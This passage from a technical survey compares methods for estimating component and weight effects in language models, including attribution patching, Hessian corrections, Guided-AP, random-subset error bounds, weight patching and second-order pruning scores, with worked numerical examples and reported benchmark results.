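provided that $\alpha$ is below 1. The saturated attention head doesn't meet this condition. Its score is 4, while its true error is about 44 times the estimate. The score is much too low as a measure of the error, but high enough to flag the head.

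$L_3$ is unknown in advance, so Zhang and Wang estimated it from Hessian-vector products at three points along each patch. They then checked whether the resulting error limit held, and it did for 82% of combinations of head and prompt in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. The violations in GPT-2 were concentrated in the first layer, where the Hessian changed fastest. Some violations were to be expected, because three points along one direction can only give a lower bound on $L_3$.

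How well the score works depends on which components are included. Across 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, its rank correlation with the true relative error was 0.48. For detecting bad estimates, meaning those with errors above 50%, the area under the ROC curve was 0.70. This is the probability that a randomly chosen bad estimate has a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, and chance is 0.5. A threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the bad estimates, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those it flagged were bad.

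When Zhang and Wang sorted components into four groups by patch size, the area was above 0.97 in every model for all but the group with the smallest patches. They found the same when they sorted by true effect. This suggests the score fails mainly for components with effects close to zero, which seldom matter, since a tiny absolute error there can be a large relative one. Researchers can't sort components by true effect without patching them first, so only the grouping by patch size is usable in practice.

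Zhang and Wang recommend correcting only the flagged components. With a threshold of 0.1 on GPT-2 small, they report 91% of the full improvement with 26% of the compute. It is unclear how this reduces compute for a single step, because calculating the reliability score $\tilde{R}$ already requires the Hessian-vector product, and adding half of the result to the attribution score takes no further passes. The reliability score is more useful for deciding which components deserve several steps or an exact patch.

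### When exact patching is faster

A correction with $K$ steps takes $2K$ backward passes per component, so five steps take as many as integrated gradients with ten points. With the number of passes equal, Zhang and Wang found no significant difference between the two methods on seven of nine tasks. The Hessian method was significantly better on the other two, both indirect object identification, with 2.97% against 3.30% in GPT-2 small and 2.94% against 3.16% in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

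Zhang and Wang argue that the Hessian correction can run on models too large for integrated gradients with a separate path for each head. Their one-step corrections took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours on models with about 8 billion parameters, compared with an estimated 25 GPU-days for integrated gradients. But taking five steps for each head separately would need as many backward passes as integrated gradients. They attribute the saving to batching, in which they process all the components together and read each correction from the joint product $H\delta$. This calculation gives 3 and 1 in the example, but their theory uses a different formula, which treats each component alone. Integrated gradients along a joint path would take just as little compute.

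Activation patching is an alternative to calculating the corrections separately, and it gives the exact answer with one forward pass. Zhang and colleagues timed both methods on indirect object identification, one layer of Gemma-2-9B at a time, correcting only the 256 neurons out of 14,336 with the highest attribution scores. The error in the table is the total absolute error across the layer, divided by the total size of the true effects.

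| Method | Neurons treated | Remaining error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | none | 1.474% | 0.3 |
| Hessian correction, one step | 256 | 1.321% | 18.7 |
| Hessian correction, five steps | 256 | 1.313% | 169.2 |
| Integrated gradients, four points | 256 | 1.313% | 73.8 |
| Exact patching | 14,336 | 0% | 125.2 |

Correcting 256 neurons in five steps took longer than patching every neuron in the layer exactly. Per neuron, the five-step correction took about 76 times as long as an exact patch, and a one-step correction took about eight times as long. Integrated gradients, using four points placed for accurate integration, reached the same error as the five-step correction in less than half the time.

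In a separate test on Qwen3-8B, one Hessian-vector product took as long as 15 exact patches. This is partly because the software ran the patches in batches of 16 and the Hessian-vector products one at a time. Still, patching with a forward pass is simpler than differentiating a gradient and leaves no approximation error. Separate Hessian corrections are therefore hard to justify for isolated effects when exact patching is possible.

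A far simpler correction, multiplying every attribution score by the same number, can also be enough if a larger intervention shrinks all the effects by roughly the same factor. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, derives a similar upper bound on the error from curvature, which grows with the square of the intervention's size. In one of Erramilli's experiments with larger interventions, though, a single fitted factor raised $R^2$ on new interventions from 0.818 to 0.960. Rescaling cannot correct the score of a component whose slope is zero, because that score stays zero.

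### Activation functions with corners

The Hessian is also uninformative for the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, and its second derivative is 0 everywhere else. If a patch moves the input from −1 to 2, the output rises by 2, but the corrected estimate is 0 because the slope and second derivative are both 0 at the starting point. Dividing the patch into five equal steps and recomputing the derivatives at the start of each gives an estimate of 1.8, all of which comes from the slopes because the Hessian terms are still 0.

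The difference between the gradients at the two ends does reflect the jump: it is 1, and half of that times the change of 3 gives an estimate of 1.5. The two-run difference can therefore measure curvature better for a patch that crosses a corner, although it still includes the effects of other components when they change too.

Duersch, Catanach and colleagues (2024), in *Curvature in the Looking-Glass*, studied this problem for weights and training loss. They moved every weight in ResNet18, an image classifier with ReLUs, by a small amount in a random direction and measured the mean squared change in the gradient. If the Hessian accounted for the change, doubling the movement would quadruple the mean squared change. It grew by less in every part of the network except the last, which has no ReLUs after it.

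Duersch and colleagues' explanation is that each movement pushes some ReLUs across zero, and every crossing adds a jump to the gradient. Doubling the movement roughly doubles the number of crossings. If the jumps point in unrelated directions, the gradient's mean squared change also doubles instead of quadrupling. They therefore conclude that the Hessian isn't always the next term to add after the gradient. Averaging over a dataset makes each jump smaller but doesn't remove it.

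Most current language models use smooth functions such as GELU and SiLU, for which the Hessian exists everywhere. But Duersch and colleagues note that the same reasoning applies when a slope changes quickly enough to resemble a step, and over a large patch GELU looks much like a ReLU. If its input moves from −3 to 2, the output rises by 1.96. The slope at −3 gives an estimate of −0.06, and adding the second-order term changes this to −0.45, which is further from the true value.

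## Combining gradient scores with a limited number of exact tests

A researcher who can run only a few hundred exact patches has to decide which components to patch and what to conclude about the thousands that remain untested.

### Ranking first, patching second

Researchers usually devote all their exact tests to verification, patching components in order of their gradient scores. Nanda proposed attribution patching mainly as a quick way to generate hypotheses for slower experiments to test.

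The slower stage can also search for a whole circuit. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) uses attribution patching to select a promising part of the model, then extracts a circuit from it with edge pruning, which is more faithful but much slower. Combining them was 46% faster than the baseline methods, with no loss of faithfulness. On indirect object identification, it also kept the middle heads that pass on information about which name is repeated. Attribution patching alone discards these heads when the circuit has to be very small, so the first stage should keep more of the model than the final circuit is expected to need.

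Kramár and colleagues judge a ranking by its cost of verified recall, which is the compute needed to produce the scores and then patch components in ranked order until all $K$ components with the largest true effects have been tested. Suppose the scores take as much compute as four forward passes, and they rank the three most important components 1st, 2nd and 40th. Finding the top two then takes 6 passes, and finding the top three takes 44. With a perfect ranking that took no compute to produce, the same searches would take 2 and 3 passes.

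Calculating this quantity requires the exact effect of every component. Researchers can therefore use it to compare methods on models small enough to test exhaustively, but not to decide when to stop patching.

### Searching without gradients

Kramár and colleagues compared gradient scores with four ways of searching by exact patching alone. The simplest is to patch components in random order, which takes half of them on average to find the one with the largest effect. The other three patch many components at once and rely on an additivity assumption, that the effect of patching a set $\eta$ is close to the sum of the isolated effects:

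$$I(\eta) \approx \sum_{n \in \eta} I(n).$$

**Random subsets.** Each run patches each component with a small probability $p$, such as 0.01. A component's score is the average effect of the runs that patch it minus the average effect of the runs that don't. Interactions bias this score by $p$ times their total. In the earlier example $M(a,b) = 3a - a^2 + 2ab$, the isolated effects are 2 and 0, and the expected scores are $2 + 2p$ and $2p$. With $p = 0.01$, the expected scores are 2.02 and 0.02. With $p = 0.5$, they are 3 and 1, the same as integrated gradients along the joint path.

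The researcher divides the components into fixed blocks, patches each block as a unit, and then tests individual components from the blocks with the largest effects. Larger blocks take fewer passes to screen but leave more irrelevant components to test individually.

**Hierarchical blocks.** Blocks contain smaller blocks, and the search keeps opening the most promising one. If only one of 19,683 components has any effect, splitting each block into three finds it in 27 passes, while testing components in random order takes about 9,800. But if a block contains two components with effects of 1 and −1, its total is zero and the search may never open it.

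On Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the important components with less compute than any of these searches, and AtP*, which corrects for saturation and cancellation, improved on it. The search took much less compute when it had to find only 90% of the top components, so the remaining false negatives were a small minority. Attribution patching did only somewhat worse on two unrelated passages of ordinary text, so its success doesn't depend on carefully matched prompts. AtP* did notably worse at predicting the effects of denoising on indirect object identification, and Kramár and colleagues could not explain why.

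This comparison dates from 2024, before RelP, GIM and the Hessian correction, so it can't be used to choose between today's gradient scores. It does show that, for heads and neurons, a gradient ranking is a better starting point than these group searches. For whole layers, where gradients are less reliable, Kramár and colleagues recommend ordinary patching, with blocks or random subsets if there are too many positions to test.

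Random subsets have since become more competitive for behaviours that a gradient can't easily measure. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) set random groups of attention heads to zero and recorded the model's accuracy on a task. Accuracy counts right answers, so it has no useful gradient. They then fitted a sparse regression, which assigns most heads an effect of exactly zero. This method assumes that only a few heads matter much, as well as that their effects are additive.

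With 100 such runs of Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics problems, the regression identified five heads whose removal lowered accuracy by 48.4 percentage points. Testing all 1,024 heads separately identified five whose removal lowered it by 47.9 points. In repeated trials, however, the regression found on average only a third of the five heads that separate testing ranked highest when it used 100 runs, and about half when it used 300. Bair and colleagues explain that two heads account for most of the drop, 35 points, and that the order of the rest is mostly noise. The method can therefore find enough heads to disable a skill, but it is a poor way to list every head involved.

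### Bounding the largest missed effect

After patching the top candidates, a researcher may still have missed an important component further down the list. To check for this, Kramár and colleagues again use random subsets. They patch random subsets of the remaining components and calculate how large any one component's effect could be.

For each component, let $\bar{i}_+$ and $\bar{i}_-$ be the average effects of the subsets with and without it, $s_+$ and $s_-$ their standard deviations, and $m_+$ and $m_-$ the numbers of subsets. Welch's t-test, a standard comparison of two averages, gives the upper limit

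$$\theta = |\bar{i}_+ - \bar{i}_-| + t^{*}\sqrt{\frac{s_+^2}{m_+} + \frac{s_-^2}{m_-}},$$

where $t^{*}$ depends on the confidence level. The largest $\theta$ among the remaining components is the bound for all of them. It needs no adjustment for the number of components, because the claim that every effect is below the bound requires every individual test to succeed.

Suppose 10,000 random subsets each include a component with probability 0.01, so about 100 contain it. If the subset effects have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the averages with and without the component differ by 0.01, the upper limit at 99% confidence is about 0.057. With four times as many subsets and the same difference, the limit falls to 0.033.

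Kramár and colleagues applied the bound to Pythia-12B, leaving out the 1,024 components that AtP* ranked highest. The bound is especially practical for averages over many prompt pairs, because each random subset can use a different pair. Calculating it then takes much less compute than patching the top 1,024 components on every pair.

The guarantee depends on the additivity assumption, since interactions bias the difference between the averages. The test also assumes that the subset effects are roughly normally distributed. Because it bounds an average effect, it can't rule out a component that matters a lot for one name and not at all for others.

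### Correcting scores without patching them

In ordinary verification, each exact patch corrects one score. Guided-AP, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, also uses exact patches to estimate the errors in unchecked scores. This works because errors on a single prompt often have the same sign. In Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of the neurons in a layer had errors of the same sign in 43% to 51% of cases, depending on the task.

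With a budget of 256 exact patches for one layer, the procedure is:

1. Compute the attribution scores and sort the neurons by the size of their scores into eight equal groups.
2. Draw eight neurons at random from each group and patch these 64 exactly. They form the pilot sample.
3. Subtract each pilot neuron's score from its exact effect, and take the median of the 64 errors.
4. Spend the other 192 patches on the largest scores outside the pilot.
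5. Use the exact effects for the 256 patched neurons, and add the median error to every other score.

The verify-more baseline uses the same compute to patch the components with the largest scores and leaves the other scores unchanged. An example with eight components and four patches shows the trade-off.

| Component | Attribution score | Exact effect | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.00 | −0.70 | 0.30 |
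| B | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| D | −0.15 | −0.10 | 0.05 |
| E | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| F | −0.08 | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| G | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| H | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Verify-more uses its four patches on A, B, C and D, which leaves a total error of 0.19 in the other four. If Guided-AP draws D, F and H as its pilot, their median error is 0.05, and it uses its last patch on A. It then adds the median to the scores of the unpatched B, C, E and G, which leaves errors of 0.10, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, a total of 0.13.

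Zhang and colleagues prove that the reduction in total error always equals

$$H - E - C.$$

$H$ is the error that the best possible shift would remove from the unmeasured scores, $E$ is the loss from estimating that shift with a pilot, and $C$ is the error that verify-more removes by using the pilot's patches on larger scores instead. Here the reduction is $H - E - C$ = 0.16 − 0 − 0.10 = 0.06. Guided-AP therefore fails when the unmeasured errors have mixed signs, which makes $H$ small, or when the pilot uses patches that were needed to correct a few large errors.

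The pilot must also be representative. If we estimate the shift from A, B, C and D, the median error is 0.105, and adding it to the other four scores raises their total error from 0.19 to 0.23. In real models too, learning the shift from the largest scores made the estimates worse than verification alone in eight of nine combinations of model and task.

### Results on a single prompt

The table shows how much lower the average error was with Guided-AP than with verify-more at the same runtime. The patches covered every MLP neuron in three layers of each model.

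| Model | Indirect object identification | Factual completion | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.4% | 26.2% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24.0% | 12.3% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.3% | 17.5% | 13.7% |

These gains are consistent, but they matter less for finding important neurons than for measuring the rest. Both methods already found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects in Gemma-2-9B. Rounding also affects errors this small. When Zhang and colleagues compared the same Gemma estimates with reference effects computed at higher precision, the reductions fell to 10–23%.

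The time Guided-AP saves depends on the accuracy required. On indirect object identification in Gemma-2-9B, it reached a total error below 1% of the total effect in 2.1 seconds per layer, while verification alone needed 2,416 patches and 16.4 seconds. On subject–verb agreement, verification alone reached the same target with 32 patches in 0.4 seconds, while Guided-AP took 1.3 seconds. On factual completion, Guided-AP did not reach the target.

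Zhang and colleagues timed Guided-AP and the one-step Hessian correction in the same test, with 30 prompts for each of the three tasks. Each cell gives the remaining error and the seconds per layer.

| Method | Indirect object identification | Factual completion | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.474%, 0.3 s | 1.828%, 0.3 s | 1.404%, 0.3 s |
| Verify-more | 1.292%, 2.6 s | 1.725%, 1.3 s | 0.909%, 1.7 s |
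| Hessian correction | 1.321%, 18.7 s | 1.758%, 18.7 s | 1.029%, 18.8 s |
| Guided-AP | 0.952%, 2.7 s | 1.230%, 1.3 s | 0.723%, 1.6 s |

The Hessian correction took 7 to 14 times as long as Guided-AP and left more error. It changed only the 256 largest scores. Verify-more replaced about as many scores with exact values and did only slightly better, so most of the remaining error must be in the scores that neither method changed. Guided-AP does better because it adjusts those scores too.

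### Errors that recur across prompts

Researchers often need a component's average effect over thousands of prompts for one task. The error in a component's gradient score is often similar from prompt to prompt, so exact patches on a few calibration prompts can correct the average over all the prompts. If a head's average attribution score is 0.20, and its exact effect exceeded its score by 0.30 on average in the calibration runs, the corrected average is 0.50. Heads that were not patched during calibration keep their original averages.

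Zhang and colleagues tested this on all the attention heads of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 1,600 exact patches spread over 50 calibration prompts. On 100 new factual-completion prompts, the correction reduced the error in the average effects by 75% for Qwen3-8B and 79% for Qwen2.5-7B. Calibration patched only 13% and 18% of the heads, respectively, which suggests that a small group of heads caused most of the error. Averaging the 1,600 exact effects without the attribution scores gave 6 to 15 times as much error across the three tasks.

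These reductions are relative to uncorrected attribution patching, a weaker baseline than verify-more. Calibration also requires a fixed amount of computation. Where the correction helped, Zhang and colleagues project that it would take about 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much computation as calibration uses, so verify-more is the better choice for shorter studies.

The correction can also increase the error in average effects. It did so by 52% on indirect object identification in Qwen2.5-7B, and it gave no clear improvement on subject–verb agreement in either model. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the component's true average error and is less than twice its size. Heads were patched for calibration on the prompts where their scores were largest, and the errors on those prompts may not be typical of the task. Drawing calibration prompts at random for each head would avoid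 this bias, but would use more patches on heads that hardly matter.

Past errors can also guide which heads to patch on each new prompt, but this choice depends on the size of a head's error, regardless of sign. If a head's error is 0.5 on half the prompts and −0.5 on the rest, its average error is zero, so no constant correction will help, but the head is still a good candidate for exact patching on every prompt. Guided-AP therefore predicts the size of each head's error separately from its sign.

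With 16 patches per prompt and a projected 10,000 prompts, choosing heads this way lowered the error on indirect object identification by 12% in Qwen3-8B but raised it by 29% in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with verify-more with the same total compute. It also did worse on factual completion in both models, where the heads with the largest scores were already the ones with the largest errors.

Second derivatives were more useful here than on single prompts. Zhang and colleagues replaced the exact calibration patches with noisy curvature estimates from random-sign Hessian-vector products. With 128 patches per prompt on factual completion, this lowered the error by 31% and 35% compared with verify-more at the same total compute, while calibration with exact patches made almost no difference. Exact patches were still better for correcting the average effects themselves on this task, where the curvature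 estimates reduced the error by only 46%.

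## Scoring weights instead of activations

In an experiment by Hase and colleagues, activation patching was a poor guide to which weights to edit. A ranking based on activations can differ completely from one based on weights, so researchers who want to edit a model, or find out what training changed, need to score the weights themselves.

Suppose an early neuron multiplies an input of 1 by its weight, and a later head multiplies the result by 3. Fine-tuning changes the neuron's weight from 0 to 1 and leaves the head's weight unchanged, so the output rises from 0 to 3. Copying the head's activation from the fine-tuned model into the original gives an output of 3, which makes the head look responsible for the change. Copying the head's weight has no effect, since both models have the same one, while copying the neuron's weight raises the output to 3.

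*Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem that a component can look critical because it collects or amplifies earlier signals, even when its own weights don't implement the behaviour.

### Deleting or replacing a weight

The derivation of attribution patching also works for weights. If a weight $w$ changes to $w'$, the first-order estimate of the change in the metric $M$ is

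$$M(w') - M(w) \approx (w' - w)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial w}.$$

Deleting the weight means setting $w'$ to 0, so the estimate becomes

$$-w\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial w}.$$

The score for a group of weights, such as all the weights of one neuron, is the sum of their individual scores. A single backward pass gives the gradient for every weight. Scoring the deletion of weights requires no corrupted prompt, but scoring their replacement requires a second set of weights, usually from the same model before or after fine-tuning.

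*Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) studies the deletion score as a measure of importance. It proves that weight times gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to the logarithm of the weight's size. The product therefore measures sensitivity to relative changes, so increasing a weight by 1% changes the loss by about 0.01 times the product. The gradient alone measures sensitivity to absolute changes, which differs from sensitivity to relative changes when some weights are a thousand times larger than others.

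### Two weights in a row

Multiplying by the weight matters because a signal usually passes through several weights in succession. The simplest case is an output of $w_1 w_2$, with $w_1 = 0.5$ and $w_2 = 2$.

| Weight | Value | Gradient | Weight × gradient | Effect of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| $w_2$ | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |

The gradient for $w_1$ is four times the gradient for $w_2$, yet deleting either weight removes the whole output. In a longer chain whose weights multiply to $P$, the gradient for weight $w_j$ is $P/w_j$, so the smallest weight always has the largest gradient. Critics of derivative-based methods object that this ranking is backwards, because a weight's contribution should be proportional to its size.

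The objection is right that raw gradients don't measure a weight's contribution, but the size of the weight doesn't either. Swapping the two values leaves the output at 1, and so does any other pair of weights with the same product. Weight times gradient is 1 for both weights, and its negative is exactly the change in output from deleting either one.

The gradient times the weight is exact here only because the output is proportional to each weight. If a later step were saturated, both gradients would almost vanish, as they do for a saturated attention head, and multiplying by the weight wouldn't correct for this.

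The scores of weights on the same path, like those of activations in different layers, shouldn't be added. Deleting both weights lowers the output by 1, but their scores add up to −2. This matters for neurons, because a neuron's slice contains both its incoming and outgoing weights. When the weights are replaced with other values, the estimate leaves out the product of the two changes. If one weight goes from 0.5 to 1 and the other from 2 to 3, the output rises by 2, but the estimate is 1.5.

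*Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (2020) generalises the point about paths. In many common architectures, the products of weight and gradient add up to the same total in every layer. A layer with more weights therefore has a lower average score, and a single cut-off across layers can remove all of it. For example, if one weight of 1 feeds four parallel weights of 0.25, the first scores 1 and the others score 0.25 each. Deleting every weight that scores below 0.5 would remove the entire second layer, and so the whole output, even though each score is correct for deleting that weight alone.

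### A few weights that break the model

Datta and colleagues tested the deletion score by setting the highest- and lowest-scoring weights to zero in three language models. In Llama 3.2 3B, deleting about 1,500 weights, or 0.5 in every million, reduced performance to almost zero on most of the tests of coding, mathematics and common sense. Deleting the same number of weights chosen by gradient alone or by size alone did much less damage.

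This shows that the product finds sensitive weights that neither factor finds alone, but not that the score predicts the effect of deleting them. The score estimates the change in loss, so deleting the weights with the most negative scores should have improved the model, but the model collapsed then too. The theorem applies to small relative changes, whereas deletion is a change of −100%, and Datta and colleagues deleted many weights at once.

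It is also doubtful that any particular skill is located in the selected weights. In Gemma 3 12B, most of them were in the last layers, whatever the task. A weight that the model needs to produce any coherent text will score highly on both mathematics and coding, even though it stores neither skill.

Datta and colleagues also used the score to choose which layer to edit when changing a fact. Choosing layers this way improved the overall editing score by an average of 3.4% across two models and four datasets, compared with a standard activation-based method. In Llama 3.2 3B, however, the two methods differed by at most about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the activation-based method did better on one dataset. Weight scores have therefore not yet solved the problem that Hase and colleagues identified.

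### Why pruning uses second derivatives

Researchers first scored weights to prune networks, which means making a network smaller by deleting some of its weights. The natural metric for pruning is the average training loss, but first-order scores on this metric are close to zero after training. This is because training moves each weight in whichever direction lowers the average loss, and stops making progress when the average slope is close to zero.

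Suppose a model has one weight $w$, always predicts $w$, and has a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-y)^2$ on a target $y$. If it has two training examples, with targets 0 and 4, the best weight is 2. The gradients on the two examples are 2 and −2, which average to 0, so the deletion score is also 0. But deleting the weight raises the average loss from 2 to 4.

The second derivative of the loss is 1, and half of it times the squared weight gives the correct increase of 2. This is the formula that Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, proposed in 1989:

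$$s_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\,h_{kk}\,w_k^2,$$

where $h_{kk}$ is the diagonal entry of the Hessian for weight $k$. It rests on three assumptions:

- The network is at a minimum of the training loss, so the first-order term is zero.
- The loss is nearly quadratic, so terms above the second order are negligible.
- Weights don't interact, so the effect of deleting several is the sum of the separate effects.

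The last assumption made the calculation possible. Their handwritten-digit network had about 2,600 adjustable weights, so its full Hessian had more than 6 million entries. A procedure similar to backpropagation approximates the Hessian's diagonal with about as much compute as the gradient takes.

Le Cun and colleagues found that deleting weights in order of this score raised the loss much less than deleting the smallest weights first. The predicted increase stayed close to the actual one until they had deleted about 800 weights, 30% of the total. Beyond that, the predictions were too low, which they attribute to interactions between weights and to higher-order terms. With retraining, they could delete about 60% of the weights with almost no drop in performance.

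The formula also works for the product example. If the target output is 1, the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1w_2-1)^2$, and at weights of 0.5 and 2 both gradients are zero. The second derivatives are 4 and 0.25, so both weights score 0.5, which is exactly the loss after deleting either one. Pruning by size would wrongly rank $w_1$ as less important.

### When the other weights can adjust

In 1992, Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, dropped the assumption that weights don't interact. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, deletes one weight and adjusts all the others to keep the loss as low as possible. The score and the adjustment are

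$$L_q = \frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}}, \qquad \delta w = -\frac{w_q}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\,H^{-1} e_q,$$

where $H^{-1}$ is the inverse of the Hessian and $e_q$ is a vector with 1 in position $q$ and 0 elsewhere. If the Hessian is diagonal, the score is the same as in Optimal Brain Damage.

Suppose two weights, both equal to 1, multiply similar inputs, and the Hessian is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

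Optimal Brain Damage gives each of the two weights a score of 0.5. Optimal Brain Surgeon gives each a score of 0.18, because it allows the remaining weight to increase to 1.8 when the other is removed, which offsets most of the resulting increase in loss.

Hassibi and Stork found that the Hessian was far from diagonal in every problem they examined. They trained small networks, starting from different initial weights, to detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Only Optimal Brain Surgeon always chose the right weight to delete. In one network, no amount of retraining could repair the other methods' wrong deletions.

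Optimal Brain Damage estimates the effect of removing a weight while leaving the others unchanged, whereas Optimal Brain Surgeon estimates the effect after the remaining weights have been adjusted to compensate. This difference matters for localisation because a weight that the model relies on heavily can get a low Optimal Brain Surgeon score if other weights could take over its role.

The predicted adjustment can also fail badly. In the product example, the loss is flat to second order if $w_1$ falls while $w_2$ rises four times as fast. Optimal Brain Surgeon therefore gives $w_1$ a score of almost zero and doubles $w_2$ to compensate for deleting $w_1$. This adjustment has no effect, because the output is 0 whenever $w_1$ is 0, whatever the value of $w_2$.

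Both formulas extend to whole slices of weights, such as a neuron or head. *S³* (2026) sums the Optimal Brain Damage scores of the weights in the slice. For Optimal Brain Surgeon, it uses the matching block of the inverse Hessian, which also accounts for interactions between those weights and adjustments to weights elsewhere.

First-order scores remain useful when the metric isn't the training loss. Training doesn't minimise the logit difference between two names, for example, so the gradient of that difference need not be close to zero. Even the loss gradient can be substantial on new data. *MoreauPruner* (2024) uses first-order scores to prune language models for this reason, and because the Hessian would take too much compute to calculate.

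### Squared gradients in place of the Hessian

The Fisher information offers a cheaper estimate of curvature. Its diagonal entry for weight $i$ is

$$F_{ii} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(y \mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x)}{\partial w_i}\right)^2\right].$$

The outer average is over inputs $x$, and the inner one is over answers $y$ drawn from the model's own predictions. Squaring comes before averaging, so positive and negative gradients don't cancel. Replacing $h_{kk}$ with $F_{kk}$ in the Optimal Brain Damage formula gives the deletion score $\tfrac{1}{2}F_{kk}w_k^2$.

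Substituting the Fisher information for the Hessian of the average loss adds a fourth assumption, that the model's predicted probabilities match the real frequencies of the answers. The two are equal if this holds, but it is only roughly true of a well-trained model. Keeping only the diagonal again ignores interactions, though K-FAC, a more detailed approximation, retains some of them.

Many programs also replace answers drawn from the model with the correct answers from the data, which gives the empirical Fisher. In the example with targets of 0 and 4, the squared loss corresponds to a model in which targets vary around the prediction with a variance of 1. Drawing answers from that model gives a Fisher information of 1, the same as the second derivative. The real targets each give a squared gradient of 4, so the empirical Fisher is 4 and overstates the effect of deletion by a factor of four.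 Adding the two gradients before squaring, a common shortcut in software, gives 0.

van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared these versions in a method that protects important weights while a network learns new tasks. On a sequence of image-classification tasks, the exact calculation gave an accuracy of 84.9%, against 83.3% for the empirical Fisher and 83.4% for the shortcut. Using the exact calculation on only 500 examples still gave 84.6%. On an easier benchmark all the versions did equally well, but the shortcut needed a protection setting orders of magnitude larger. The practical lesson for localisation is to save compute by using fewer examples. A language model has tens of thousands of possible next tokens, however, so the exact inner average is seldom affordable, and drawing one token from the model's predictions is an unbiased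 alternative.

Some researchers rank weights by Fisher information alone, which has the same problem as ranking them by raw gradients. In the product example, $w_1$ has 16 times the Fisher information of $w_2$. Multiplying each weight's Fisher information by the square of the weight makes the two scores equal again.

Neither version of the score is specific to a behaviour. A high value means that the weight affects the model's predictions on the chosen inputs, but it doesn't show which aspect of the predictions it affects or in which direction.

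### Transplanting weights between models

Sun and colleagues tested weights directly by moving them from an instruction-tuned model into its base model. They used three pairs of Llama models and six kinds of instruction, such as writing in all capitals or avoiding commas.

Their metric is based on an internal state, because a single next token is weak evidence of whether a model will follow an instruction throughout a long answer. They ran the tuned model on prompts with and without the instruction and averaged the difference in the residual stream at one layer to get a direction associated with the instruction. The metric $\mathcal{F}$ is the similarity between the model's state at that layer and this direction.

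For each component $c$, they then copied its weights from the tuned model into the base model, ran the same prompt, and calculated how much of the gap between the models the transplant closed:

$$E(c) = \frac{\mathcal{F}(\text{base with } c \text{ from tuned}) - \mathcal{F}(\text{base})}{\mathcal{F}(\text{tuned}) - \mathcal{F}(\text{base})}.$$

The first-order version replaces the numerator with the sum of weight change times gradient over the component's slice, using gradients from the base model. The table shows how many of the top components the two methods shared, averaged over the six instructions, and how long each method took to score every neuron on three consumer graphics cards.

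| Model | Top 20 heads shared | Top 1,000 neurons shared | Exact transplants | First-order scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66% | 80% | 25 hours | 6 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 53% | 5.6 days | 5 seconds |
| Llama 2 13B | 66% | 49% | 20 days | 28 seconds |

An overlap of 49% is far above chance (about 0.2%), but the first-order scores still left about half of the most important neurons out of the top 1,000. The decline with model size may partly reflect a stricter test, since 1,000 neurons are 0.44% of the total in the smallest model and 0.18% in the largest. The overlap doesn't show how far down the first-order ranking the missing neurons were. If most were in the top 10,000, exact transplants could find them in well under a day.

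Exact transplants of every head took 6 minutes in the smallest model and 52 in the largest, so the approximation saves too little time on heads to justify an overlap of only two thirds.

### Early neurons and later heads

For the instruction to write in capitals, activation patching pointed mainly to attention heads in the middle layers, while weight transplants pointed to neurons in the early layers. Few components ranked highly under both methods.

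Sun and colleagues tested the difference by disabling or restoring groups of components. Disabling a few of the heads ranked highest by activation patching sharply reduced the tuned model's performance, but restoring those heads in the base model recovered little. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. They conclude that the early neurons are the likely source of the signal, which the middle heads collect and pass on.

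They also traced which neurons' weight changes fed into each of the top 20 heads from activation patching. For the head that matched best, weight patching had also identified 54% to 57% of the traced neurons, averaged over the six instructions. Across all 20 heads, the average was 34% to 37%. This overlap supports the proposed route but isn't fully independent evidence, because the tracing score also multiplies weight changes by gradients.

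The method favours early neurons, partly because a head's slice includes only its query and output weights. Key and value weights are left out because several heads share them in newer Llama models. If tuning changed what a head copies by altering its value weights, the transplant would miss that change.

The scores also depend on whether weights are transplanted into the base model or the tuned one. Suppose an input of 1 is multiplied by two successive weights, which are 0.1 and 1 in the base model and 1 and 3 in the tuned one, so that the output rises from 0.1 to 3. Transplanting the first tuned weight into the base model closes 31% of the gap, but transplanting the second closes only 7%, because the first weight is still 0.1. Putting the base weights back into the tuned model one at a time removes 93% and 69% of the gap, respectively. Later weights therefore look much less important when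 tested in the base model than in the tuned one.

Weight patching also finds only weights that tuning changed. If the base model already had the weights needed for writing in capitals, they would be nearly the same in both models and would score close to zero. A large change doesn't guarantee a high score either. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) compared base models with versions trained for reasoning and found that the layers with the largest shifts in a gradient-based measure were not generally the ones whose weights had changed most.

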